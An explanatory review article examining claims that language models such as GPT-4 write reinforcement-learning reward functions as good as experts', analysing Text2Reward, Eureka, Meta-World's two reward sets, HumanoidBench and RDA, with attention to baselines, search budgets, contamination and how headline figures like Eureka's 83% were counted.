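# Do Language Models Write Better Rewards Than Experts? Baselines, Contamination and Fair Comparison

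## What is compared when a model's reward is set against an expert's?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent might control a simulated robot arm or a character in a game. At each step it observes its surroundings and acts, and a piece of code called the reward function returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, so that it collects as much reward as possible. Nobody shows the agent how to do the task, so a great deal depends on the reward function, which experts can spend a long time getting right. Since 2023 researchers have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write reward functions, and several papers have reported that these match or beat those written by human experts.

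To compare a model's reward function with an expert's, researchers train policies on each and compare the policies, rather than the code, by a separate measure. The result depends on the code, the training, the measure, and how the model and the expert each arrived at their code.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The robot-arm simulation toolkit robosuite includes a task called Lift, in which an arm has to raise a cube off a table. Lift has two reward functions. The sparse one gives 2.25 if the arm has lifted the cube and 0 otherwise. The dense one adds three terms: a reaching term that rises from 0 to 1 as the gripper nears the cube, a grasping term of 0.25 while the gripper holds it, and a lifting term of 1 once the cube is off the table. Its maximum is also 2.25.

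An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never grasps and lifts the cube. Nearly every early attempt therefore earns 0 under the sparse reward, and the training algorithm has no basis for favouring one movement over another. Under the dense reward, moving a few centimetres closer to the cube raises the reward, so the policy can improve from the start, learning first to reach, then to grasp, then to lift. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the same reason for preferring dense rewards in *Text2Reward*, one of the first systems to have a language model write such code.

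The terms themselves are a matter of choice. In SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another robot simulator, the reaching term for a similar cube task is 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance from gripper to cube in metres. It is 0.54 at 5 cm, 0.24 at 10 cm and less than 0.01 at 30 cm, so an arm that starts far away gets hardly any signal. The tutorial's lifting term grows by one point for every 2 cm of height, while robosuite's is a flat 1. These two human-written rewards differ noticeably even though the tasks are much the same, and either could serve as "the expert reward" in a comparison.

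The extra terms in a dense reward help when agents rarely succeed by chance and the terms are well made. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents in a small grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with the sparse reward alone and 97.6% of the time with a dense reward that a language model wrote and then revised after short test runs. On an easier task, crossing a room with lava in it, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with the sparse reward but only 38.2% with a model's first-draft dense reward, though results varied widely between runs in both cases.

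Dense rewards can also go wrong in subtle ways. Suppose a designer changes the Lift task so that the episode ends as soon as the cube leaves the table, but keeps the dense reward the same. Gripping the cube without lifting it now earns up to 1.25 per step, or about 1,250 over a 1,000-step episode, while lifting it earns 2.25 once and ends the episode. The best policy is therefore to delay lifting as long as possible. robosuite avoids this problem by running episodes for a fixed number of steps, so a lifted cube keeps earning 2.25 per step. Wang and colleagues call this kind of fault reward flooding, and found it was one of the two most common faults in rewards that a model wrote in a single attempt.

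### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two things that people tend to run together: the reward an agent learns from, and the measure by which its designer judges it. In current notation, their problem is to find

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here M is the environment, and 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration. 𝒜_M is the whole training procedure, which takes a reward function R and produces a trained policy. F is the benchmark score of that policy. 𝔼 denotes an average, needed because two training runs with the same reward but different seeds (random starting points) produce different policies. Singh and colleagues scored the agent's whole learning history across a range of environments, whereas later work mostly scores the finished policy in a single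 environment. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known system of this kind, gives a language model a description of the task and has it write reward code to maximize F(𝒜_M(R)).

For the cube, F might be the share of test episodes in which the arm lifts the cube and holds it up for two seconds, so eight successes in ten would give F = 0.8. R might be a sum of terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The agent learns only from R, but F is all the designer cares about. A policy that earns a very high total R while dropping the cube every time is therefore worthless to the designer.

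The best R need not resemble F, as an experiment by Singh and colleagues showed. Their agent lived in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to the score, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The reward that copied the score most directly, positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Every reward that beat the best score-based one included a penalty for thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and rewards that made drinking too attractive kept the agent from eating often enough.

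Singh and colleagues suspected that the plain copy failed partly because it contained no negative numbers, which this learning algorithm needed in order to explore. So the best reward for one 𝒜 may not be the best for another. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) confirmed in computational experiments that people can overfit a reward function to a learning algorithm and its settings.

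Similarity to the expert's code is also a poor guide to a reward's quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, measured the distance between model-written rewards and the human-written ones included with two test suites. Across tasks, that distance had almost no correlation with the resulting policies' scores (−0.08 on one suite and +0.08 on the other), although the correlation was stronger on some individual tasks.

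### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add a dense term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward without changing which policy is best. Here s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, Φ (the "potential") is any function that rates situations, and γ is a discount, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ measures how close the gripper is to the cube, moving in earns a bonus, moving away brings a penalty of about the same size, and going back and forth gains nothing. Over an episode the terms cancel and leave only the potential of the starting situation, which no policy can affect. (When episodes have a finite length, the potential of the final situation must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026)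 points out.) Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked this on a toy problem with three states and found the same best policy even under misleading potentials up to 20 times as large as the task's own reward. But Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Most model-written rewards are free-form code that doesn't follow this formula, and Hounwanou and colleagues note that the rewards from Eureka and Text2Reward lack the guarantee. Experts mostly work without it too. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes in robotics have relied on direct shaping, which doesn't provide it. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the best possible policy, and a training run of limited length may get nowhere near that,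 so finding out which of two rewards is better requires training policies on both.

### The search loop

A model's first attempt at a reward is often poor, so most methods put the model in a loop called a reward search. Human designers follow the same loop by hand, a process jokingly called "graduate student descent".

To begin the search, researchers give the model a description of the task and some account of the environment, often its source code. They remove the reference reward, which is the human-written reward that ships with the benchmark. The model then writes one or more candidate rewards, which are checked to make sure the code runs. Xie and colleagues found that returning error messages to the model cut the rate of faulty code from 10% to nearly zero. Some methods also discard a candidate if it fails to rank recorded successes above recorded failures.

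The method then trains at least one policy for each surviving candidate, either from scratch or from an earlier policy, and scores the results. A supervised search scores them with the benchmark score or the reference reward. An unsupervised search has access to neither, and may use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to judge frames of the trained policy at work. Many methods keep only the top candidate, while others keep a population. Finally, the language model receives the code to improve, along with feedback such as how the value of each reward term changed during training, and writes the next batch of candidates.

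*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records one such round in detail, in which a robot arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight candidate rewards that all passed the checks. After a million simulator steps of training on each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded, though the model and the learning algorithm were the same throughout. The study's standard set-up has five rounds of eight candidates, for a total of 40 trained policies and 40 million simulator steps. That total is the search budget. One complete search is a restart, and some researchers run several restarts and keep the best result.

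### The test suites

Most of the comparisons take place in simulation, on a small number of public test suites:

- Isaac Gym is a simulator that runs on graphics chips for speed, and its tasks range from balancing a pole on a cart to walking on four legs and handling objects with a robot hand.
- Bi-DexHands has 20 tasks for a pair of simulated human-like hands, such as passing an object across or turning a cup by 180 degrees.
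- Meta-World is a set of tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg, and many papers use a subset of ten called MT10.
- ManiSkill covers object handling with realistic physics, from stacking cubes to opening cabinet doors.
- Gym MuJoCo has simple jointed bodies that run, hop, swim, reach or balance.
- HumanoidBench uses a full simulated humanoid, for tasks such as walking and crawling.

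Meta-World clearly separates R from F. The reference reward is a dense sum worth up to 10 points per step, and the score is the share of episodes in which a success flag comes on at least once. The running and hopping tasks in Gym MuJoCo have no success flag, so researchers have to choose an F. Wang and colleagues used the average total reward per episode, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used distance covered, and Xie and colleagues judged from videos whether the robot had done what they asked.

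### Where the two sides can differ

The "expert" in these papers is nearly always the reference reward. Ma and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that the people who wrote it were active reinforcement learning researchers who had designed the tasks. That is a fair point, but a benchmark's reward only has to train a working policy, not one that reaches the highest possible F.

The reference reward is also a single finished function, usually with no record of how many drafts came before it. The model's reward may be the best of dozens that a search has trained with and scored. If the search is supervised, it chooses the best one by the benchmark score or something close to it, so the model's reward has been optimized for roughly the same measure that is later used to compare it with the expert's. The expert may or may not have tuned the reference reward in this way.

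The learning algorithm can bias the comparison the other way. Ma and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained on the model's rewards using settings that had been tuned to make the human rewards work well. Given what Booth and colleagues found about overfitting, this probably favours the expert. A learner can also be too strong for a useful comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a deliberately modest learner on Meta-World because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, and a tie between model and expert would then mean very little.

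The comparison also depends on the choice of F and on when researchers measure it, since a policy's best checkpoint during training can score much better than its last. The suites and their reference rewards are public, so a model's training data may already include the expert's reward, a problem known as contamination.

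## What did the first papers claim, and what did they measure?

The claim that language models design rewards as well as experts developed over three papers between June and October 2023, as the model took on more of the work. In June it filled in the numbers of a reward that people had built. In September it wrote whole reward functions in a single draft, and in October it revised its drafts using training results. The comparison also changed, since the June paper didn't include an expert reward.

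### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wanted people to be able to command a robot in ordinary language. They did not expect a model trained on general text to write a reward for a particular robot directly, because tuning rewards takes expert knowledge. Google's *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis* (2023), a blog post on the work from August of that year, makes the same point. So the team built the reward themselves, in this form, and had GPT-4 set its parameters:

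$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Here s is the robot's situation and a is its action. Each r_i is a gap between what the robot is doing and what it should be doing, such as the difference between its torso height and a target height ψ_i. The function n_i turns the gap into a penalty that is zero when the gap is zero, and w_i is the penalty's weight. Yu and colleagues wrote 11 kinds of gap for a four-legged robot, including torso height, pitch, forward speed and foot positions, and 5 for an arm with a dexterous hand. They also picked default weights that kept the terms about the same size.

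GPT-4 first completed an English template about the motion, filling in blanks for quantities such as how many degrees the torso should pitch upward. A second call to GPT-4 turned the completed description into function calls that set the targets. For example, if the user wants the robot to stand on its hind legs, a sensible height target is 0.65 m, because the prompt gives the robot's height as about 0.3 m on all fours and 0.65 m upright. The height term is then −(0.65 − 0.3)², or about −0.12, when the robot is on all fours, and it rises to 0 as the robot stands up.

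Yu and colleagues passed this reward to a planner instead of training a policy on it. The planner works out a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. This was fast enough for a user to watch the robot and correct it as it moved. They taught the four-legged robot to moonwalk this way, with four instructions.

The tests covered 17 tasks that the team had made up, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for the hand. They ranged from turning to face the sunset to lifting two objects at once. For each task GPT-4 wrote 10 responses, and the planner ran each one 50 times. The headline result was that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, against 50% for Code-as-Policies, an earlier method in which a language model writes a program out of ready-made skills. (Ninety per cent of 17 is 15.3, so the figure is either rounded or an average over repeated tries.)

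Yu and colleagues had also chosen the ready-made skills, which for the four-legged robot were facing a direction, walking, and setting a leg's joint angles. Code-as-Policies did well where these fitted the task and poorly elsewhere, so a richer set of skills might have narrowed the gap. In a second comparison, GPT-4 wrote the function calls directly from the user's request, without the English description. When asked to open a drawer, this version often omitted any reward for bringing the hand to the handle.

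These results show that language models can control robots well by writing rewards. They don't show whether those rewards are as good as an expert's, because nobody wrote rewards for the 17 tasks by hand. Experts also designed the building blocks for the model's rewards, and Yu and colleagues named reliable reward design from scratch as future work.

### First drafts of free-form code

Xie and colleagues took up that problem in September with Text2Reward, and they did compare the results with expert rewards. They gave GPT-4 an outline of the environment, written as Python classes by people who knew it. The class for the robot arm, for example, lists the position of its gripper and a function that checks whether it is holding a given object. GPT-4 then wrote a complete reward function, in which it could use any terms or conditions.

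The prompt for the ManiSkill tasks gave the model general advice on writing a reward. It listed the usual ingredients: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, and a term to regularize the robot's actions. It also recommended dividing the reward into stages with if-else statements. These are the basics of an expert's reward for this kind of task, though the model still had to choose the variables, formulas and weights.

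Xie and colleagues tried two versions. In the zero-shot version, the model had only the prompt. In the few-shot version, which they tested on ManiSkill, it also received one example, the expert reward for the other task with the most similar description. They excluded the target task's own reward so that the model could not copy it.

That precaution has limits when two tasks are closely related, as the code in the paper's appendix shows for ManiSkill's Lift Cube and Pick Cube tasks. The expert reward for Lift Cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, while the one for Pick Cube gives 5 and 1. GPT-4's few-shot rewards swap these weights, giving 5 and 1 for Lift Cube and 2.25 and 0.25 for Pick Cube, most likely because each task's expert reward served as the example for the other. Both few-shot rewards also use the expert's reaching term, 1 − tanh(5d), unchanged. Xie and colleagues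 list Pick Cube among the tasks where the few-shot reward beat the expert's, and they take the different weights as a sign that language models can tune a reward's numbers. But GPT-4 appears to have copied those weights from the expert reward for Lift Cube.

The main comparison covered 17 tasks, ten from Meta-World and seven from ManiSkill. GPT-4 could correct errors that came up when the code ran, but it got no feedback from training. Xie and colleagues found its rewards similar to or better than the reference rewards on 13 of the 17 tasks. They found its rewards better on four tasks, two for speed of learning (opening a cabinet door and pressing a handle) and two for success rate (picking up a cube and opening a drawer). These four are presumably among the 13, which leaves four other tasks where the expert's reward was better.

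Xie and colleagues based "similar" on learning curves. For each task they plotted the mean success rate of five seeds over the course of training, with a shaded band for the standard deviation. They compared how high the curves ended and how soon they got there, but gave no margin within which two curves counted as equal, and no statistical test. Chance can strongly affect a mean of five seeds. On a task that a policy either masters or fails completely, one unlucky seed moves the mean by 20 percentage points. On ManiSkill the model also had two entries per task, zero-shot and few-shot, while the expert had one.

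In the cabinet door task, the expert's reward has a final stage for steadying the door once it is open. The few-shot reward leaves this stage out, which made the task easier to learn and led the policy to finish it slightly differently. The omission was reasonable, because the description given to GPT-4 treats the task as finished once the door is open far enough. But the two rewards encouraged slightly different behaviour, so the faster curve doesn't show that the model found a better way to teach what the expert had in mind.

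Text2Reward also gave early evidence on whether free-form code matters. Xie and colleagues adapted the prompt from Yu and colleagues, but could apply it to only two ManiSkill tasks because it treats each object as a single point, which doesn't work for tasks like pushing a swivel chair. They then took the expert rewards for six tasks and deleted every if-else statement, which removed the stages and left a plain sum of terms. Policies trained on these rewards did about as well as those trained on the zero-shot rewards on three simple tasks, but failed on three harder ones. The stages therefore matter even when an expert has chosen all the terms.

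Six further tasks had no expert-written reward for comparison. They used two simulated bodies from Gym MuJoCo, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", and included front flips, lying down and waving a leg. Xie and colleagues watched 100 test episodes per task, agreed among themselves which ones succeeded, and reported success rates of 94% to 100%. They said they judged by eye because there were no expert rewards. That is true of the flips and the leg-waving, but two of the six tasks were to move forward, and Gym MuJoCo provides a reward for that with both bodies. The result shows that a model can write a workable reward for an unusual request, although the people who built the system also judged its success.

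When the first draft of a reward failed, a person could watch a video of the trained policy and describe the problem in plain language. On the Stack Cube task, the robot placed one cube on another but wouldn't let go. Xie and colleagues told GPT-4 that the robot should release the cube, and in the next round asked for a denser reward. Over these two rounds, the few-shot version's success rate rose from zero to nearly 100%. The same kind of feedback helped much less when the first draft was a weaker zero-shot one.

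### Adding an automatic search

Ma and colleagues posted *Eureka* on 19 October 2023, with "human-level reward design" in its title. They replaced the person watching videos with an automatic loop and dropped the hand-written outline of the environment. Instead, a script extracted the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes, and GPT-4 received that code and a short task description. The description came from the benchmark's documentation where possible.

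Some of those descriptions were muddled. The one for the DoorCloseInward task, for instance, describes opening a closed door. A search that scores its candidates can recover from a mistake like this by discarding rewards for the wrong behaviour, which get low scores, but a method that writes a single draft can't.

Eureka runs a supervised reward search. In each round, it trains one policy on each of 16 candidate rewards and keeps the candidate with the highest benchmark score. It then sends GPT-4 a record of the training, which Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection, with advice on how to read it. For example, if a term has hardly changed, the model should rescale, rewrite or discard it. Each search ran for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, so they trained 400 policies for each reward they reported.

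Ma and colleagues' appendix gives an example of such a revision. A simulated hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations, and the score was the number of successes in a row. The first-round reward, a single term that grew as the object neared its target, scored 9.29. GPT-4 kept that term and added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. The revised reward scored 10.43.

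However, the new term doesn't match its description. When the object's angular speed ω exceeds 5, the code subtracts exp(−10(ω − 5)). This penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold but falls to 0.007 by ω = 5.5, so the code barely penalizes very fast spinning. Perhaps the odd penalty helped anyway, or perhaps the second training run did better than the first by chance. This kind of search keeps whatever scores well, so a good score isn't evidence that the model explained its code correctly.

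### What the 83% counts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and all 20 from Bi-DexHands. They compared it with the reference rewards (which they call Human), the benchmark score used as a reward (Sparse), and a version of Language to Rewards. According to the abstract, Eureka's rewards "outperform human experts on 83% of the tasks", with an average normalized improvement of 52%.

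The 83% is 24 tasks out of 29. No other whole number fits, since 23 would be 79% and 25 would be 86%. The results section gives the breakdown: all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. But there the wording is that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with human level. The 24 therefore include ties, which the abstract counts as wins. The October 2023 version and the later conference version have the same mismatch, and neither gives the number of ties in its text. (A figure caption goes further and has Eureka outperforming the human rewards "across all tasks", which the 15 out of 20 rules out.)

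A tie with the reference reward is stronger evidence of skill in reward design on a hard two-handed task than on an easy one. Two of the nine Isaac Gym tasks are balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a ball on a table, both scored by how long the agent keeps the pole or ball up. Even the rewards from Language to Rewards were comparable there, so a tie on those tasks is weak evidence of that skill. A fair reading of the 24 is that Eureka did about as well as the reference reward or better on most tasks and worse on five, all of them two-handed.

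The 52% is an average of human-normalised scores over all 29 tasks. A few tasks had extreme values, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The scores are in units of the human reward's gain over the sparse reward, so 52% does not mean that the robots succeeded 52% more often.

The pooled results are stronger evidence than the count of tasks. On Bi-DexHands, Ma and colleagues trained five policies on each method's final reward for each of the 20 tasks, or 100 runs per method. They reported the mean, median and interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs) with 95% confidence intervals, and Eureka came out ahead on all three measures. This is considerably more evidence than Text2Reward's learning curves provide. However, the intervals cover only random variation in the final training runs and leave out variation in the search, because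 Eureka's final reward was the best from five searches.

"Outperform" also means only a higher benchmark score. For the running humanoid, the score was forward speed. To get a more natural gait, Ma and colleagues had a person guide one search with written comments instead of the automatic record. The resulting policy ran at 5.58, against 7.53 for the best ordinary Eureka policy. They then showed videos of both to 20 students who had not worked on the project, and 15 preferred the slower runner. In an extra test on the Gym MuJoCo humanoid, Eureka's reward produced a speed of 7.68 and the official reward 5.92. But the official reward also includes a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for effort, so its designers were not after speed alone.

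Ma and colleagues also checked whether Eureka was merely restating the human rewards. For the Isaac Gym tasks, they measured how closely the two rewards correlated across the steps of a training run. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively but still scored higher. The correlation was lowest on the hardest tasks, where Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal.

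On a selection of Bi-DexHands tasks, Ma and colleagues also started the search from the human reward instead of GPT-4's first draft. The resulting rewards beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task tried. For pouring from a kettle, the success rate rose from 0.11 with the human reward to 0.91 with the revised one, though a reward with an 11% success rate is easy to beat. Ma and colleagues conclude that human designers know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

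### The rebuilt baseline

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with Language to Rewards, most of which they had to rebuild. Its original templates and reward terms were for two particular robots, so new robots and tasks needed new ones. They wrote a template and a set of terms for each Isaac Gym task, and one general set for all of Bi-DexHands. Wherever they could, they based the terms on components of the human-written reward.

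This favoured the baseline by giving it parts of the expert's solution that Eureka never saw, but other changes probably hurt it. All its reward terms had equal weight, whereas Yu and colleagues had balanced theirs by hand. The original relied on numerical targets, but many of these environments change the target during training, so the rebuilt version could only relate one thing to another, such as an object to its goal. The rebuilt version also had to train policies by reinforcement learning, while the original used a planner. One of the resulting rewards for the humanoid consisted of torso height, speed and heading, and earned a human-normalised score of 0.

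Ma and colleagues write that the need for manual engineering "makes comparison difficult", because it is unclear how much human tuning the baseline, Language to Rewards, should get. More work on its terms would have made it stronger, but at some point it would have become a human-written reward with a language model choosing the parts. Only the number of candidates was clearly matched. Language to Rewards had 16 per run, the same as Eureka's first round, and it was already behind at that point. This supports free-form code over that particular set of terms, but the comparison with human experts has to be judged separately.

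### What the search contributed

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's average scores started below human level on both suites and passed it over later rounds. Even the best of 16 first drafts therefore did not match the experts on average, and "human-level" describes the search as a whole. Text2Reward's good results with single drafts don't contradict this, because its tasks were different and mostly involved one robot arm with a simple gripper.

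Ma and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes.

The first test removed the record of the individual reward terms, so GPT-4 received only the changes in the benchmark score during training. The average human-normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Ma and colleagues averaged over the five searches for this test, whereas elsewhere they took the best one. Averaging is a sensible way to measure the effect of feedback, but it means the 28.6% can't be compared directly with the headline 52%.

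To test whether revision helps, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first drafts with no feedback and compared the best of these with the result of two ordinary rounds of 16. The best first draft did worse on both suites, but they only plotted the results and did not state the size of the gap. On this basis they call the evolutionary search "indispensable". The experiment shows that two rounds with revision beat the same number of first drafts, but a full search has five rounds and 80 candidates, and they did not report a test with 80 first drafts.

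The last ablation replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Scores dropped, but Eureka still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks. Ma and colleagues again show this in a chart, without giving numbers in the text. Xie and colleagues had found that the choice of model mattered a good deal without search. On Meta-World, single drafts from two open models of the time, Llama 2 and Code Llama, trained worse policies than GPT-4's on most tasks. Search may partly make up for a weaker model, since a batch of 16 needs only one good candidate. Or several of the Isaac Gym tasks may be easy enough for a weaker model.

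### The claims side by side

The table lists each headline claim, what it was compared with, and what was measured. Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, but that demonstration had no human-written reward to compare with.

| Source | Claim | Tasks | Comparator | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Handles 90% of tasks reliably, against 50% | 17 of their own, on two simulated robots | Code-as-Policies; no expert reward | 10 responses per task, 50 runs of each |
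| Xie and colleagues, manipulation | Similar to or better than experts on 13 of 17 tasks, better on 4 | 10 from Meta-World, 7 from ManiSkill | Reference rewards | Learning curves over five seeds |
| Xie and colleagues, locomotion | 94–100% success | 6 on Gym MuJoCo bodies | None | Their own verdicts on 100 filmed episodes per task |
| Ma and colleagues, share of tasks | Outperforms experts on 83% of tasks | 9 from Isaac Gym, 20 from Bi-DexHands | Reference rewards | 24 of 29 tasks with a higher or equal score |
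| Ma and colleagues, size of gain | 52% average normalized improvement | The same 29 | Reference rewards, measured from the sparse reward | Mean human-normalised score, limited to 0–3 per task |

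## Who wrote the expert rewards, and how good are they?

Xie and colleagues describe the reference rewards in their comparison as carefully tuned by human experts. The people who wrote those rewards, however, wanted a benchmark for other researchers to compare learning algorithms, and had no reason to expect that their rewards would be compared with a language model's. The quality of expert rewards varies between benchmarks, and in at least one case between versions of the same benchmark.

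### Two human rewards for the same tasks

Ten of the 17 tasks in Text2Reward's main comparison come from Meta-World, which has had two complete sets of human-written rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how each set came about.

The first set's designers (V1) wrote one reward for picking up an object and placing it at a goal, then cut it down to make the others. The original reward led the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, go down, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any walls, move above the goal and go down again. For the reaching task, for example, they kept only the part about moving to a goal. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others a policy could maximize the "expert" reward and still rarely succeed, which means the reward was faulty.

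At some point the maintainers overwrote V1 with a new set of about 50 separate rewards, V2, without documenting the change. V2's designers wanted PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to reach a high success rate on every task within 20 million steps. When PPO fell short on a task, they could add terms to that task's reward until PPO did well enough. PPO eventually reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

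The V2 designers in effect searched for rewards by hand, using the success rate as feedback, though nobody recorded how many rounds it took. Unlike a model's search, theirs also aimed to dictate as little as possible about how the arm moves and to keep all 50 rewards on similar scales. They found it hard to meet every aim at once and settled for doing fairly well on each, instead of trying to get the highest possible success rate.

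McLean and colleagues then trained the same algorithms on both sets. The table shows success rates for three methods that train a single policy on all ten MT10 tasks at once. Each was run with ten seeds.

| Algorithm | V1 rewards | V2 rewards | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 13.5 |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 47.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 21.8 |

"The human reward" for Meta-World can therefore mean either of two baselines that are 13 to 47 points apart. Mixing them up has already misled researchers. The paper that introduced MOORE listed it at 88.7% and Soft Modularization at 71.8%, but the first figure came from V2 and the second from V1. When McLean and colleagues trained both methods on V2, Soft Modularization scored slightly higher.

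These figures come from multi-task training, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be with training on one task at a time. The V1 reward for picking and placing starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success, and other V1 rewards have different scales. A single network that has to predict future reward for ten such tasks at once learns badly, and McLean and colleagues think this explains much of V1's poor performance. Papers on reward design usually train a separate policy for each task, which avoids this problem but won't fix a V1 reward that is itself faulty. The gap also depends on the learning algorithm. With MAML, a method for learning to adapt quickly to new tasks, there was no statistical difference between the two sets of rewards.

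Xie and colleagues say only that the expert rewards came from the original codebases. Meta-World's designers had already reported results with V2 by 2021, so a 2023 paper most likely used V2. That would make the baseline strong and leave little room to beat it. If the human reward already trains a policy that succeeds about 90% of the time, a model's reward can clearly beat it only by making learning faster. If the paper used V1, some of the wins would have been easy. The choice of version doesn't affect Eureka's 83%, because Ma and colleagues didn't use Meta-World.

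### HumanoidBench: strong models or a weak baseline?

Meta-World's V2 designers kept working until a standard algorithm succeeded. For *HumanoidBench*, Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024) created 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid with two dexterous hands, and wrote rewards that mostly combine dense terms with bonuses for completing subtasks. They ran leading learning algorithms for about 48 hours each, and all of them finished below the success threshold on most tasks. Sferrazza and colleagues attributed this mainly to the size of the problem, since the robot has 61 separate controls. They had built the benchmark to show where current algorithms struggle, so unlike Meta-World's designers, they had no reason to revise the rewards when results were poor. As a result, for most of the tasks, nobody had shown that the reference reward could train a successful policy.

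*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written rewards with these expert rewards on four of the object-handling tasks. In the RDA system, GPT-5 writes the rewards, then revises them to fix problems it finds in videos of the trained policies. The table gives average success rates on those four tasks and on 12 ManiSkill tasks.

| Rewards | HumanoidBench, 4 tasks | ManiSkill, 12 tasks |
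|---|---|---|
| Human-written, dense | 8% | 74% |
| RDA | 42% | 90% |
| Eureka, rebuilt with GPT-5 | Slightly above RDA | 87% |

Lee and colleagues take the 8% as a sign that engineering rewards by hand is difficult for long, complex tasks. This view has some merit. They trained every policy with the same learning algorithm, and GPT-5 wrote better rewards, so the robot's 61 controls can't be the whole explanation for the failures.

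But the 8% is weak evidence about what experts can do. For each HumanoidBench task, an RDA search trained 40 policies and used 240 to 360 GPU-hours, while the human baseline was a single reward, written for another purpose and never shown to work. The sample is also small. Each average covers 12 results, from four tasks with three seeds each, and 8% and 42% are very close to 1/12 and 5/12, so a handful of successful runs could account for the whole difference.

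RDA can also start training a new candidate from the best policy of the previous round, so its final policy may have trained for longer in total than the policy trained on the human reward. This probably matters little, because when Lee and colleagues added the same feature to Eureka in a separate test, its success rate rose only from 50% to 55%.

They also had a second model, GPT-4.1, rate how well each policy followed a written instruction. On HumanoidBench, the human rewards averaged 0.25 out of 1 and RDA averaged 0.70. But HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. Their instruction for the package task is to stand behind the package, maintain contact and push it to the goal, while the benchmark's definition requires only that the package reach a target position. A low rating therefore partly reflects a failure to follow an instruction that the reward's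 designers never saw.

The HumanoidBench result mostly reflects a weak baseline, so ManiSkill is better evidence about the models. The human rewards there clearly work, and both model-based methods still beat them by 13 to 16 points. A broken baseline can't easily explain that lead, but it too came from a search that trained 20 policies per task. ManiSkill therefore shows a modest advantage for models that are allowed to search.

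### How people design rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Ma and colleagues, citing the same work, report that 89% considered their rewards sub-optimal. No whole number out of 24 gives 89%, so presumably some people skipped that question.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. Seventeen were PhD students, and the rest were a postdoctoral researcher, master's students and advanced undergraduates, all with research experience or an in-depth course in the field. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The first 12 participants struggled so much that the researchers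 shrank the grid from 6-by-6 to 4-by-4 for the others.

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that did the task properly. This fell to 47% for opposite corners, so 53% of participants submitted a reward that fails in some layouts, even though the task required only four numbers. Participants could have avoided the problem by using the plain sparse reward, which every available algorithm could learn from, but 97% added shaping.

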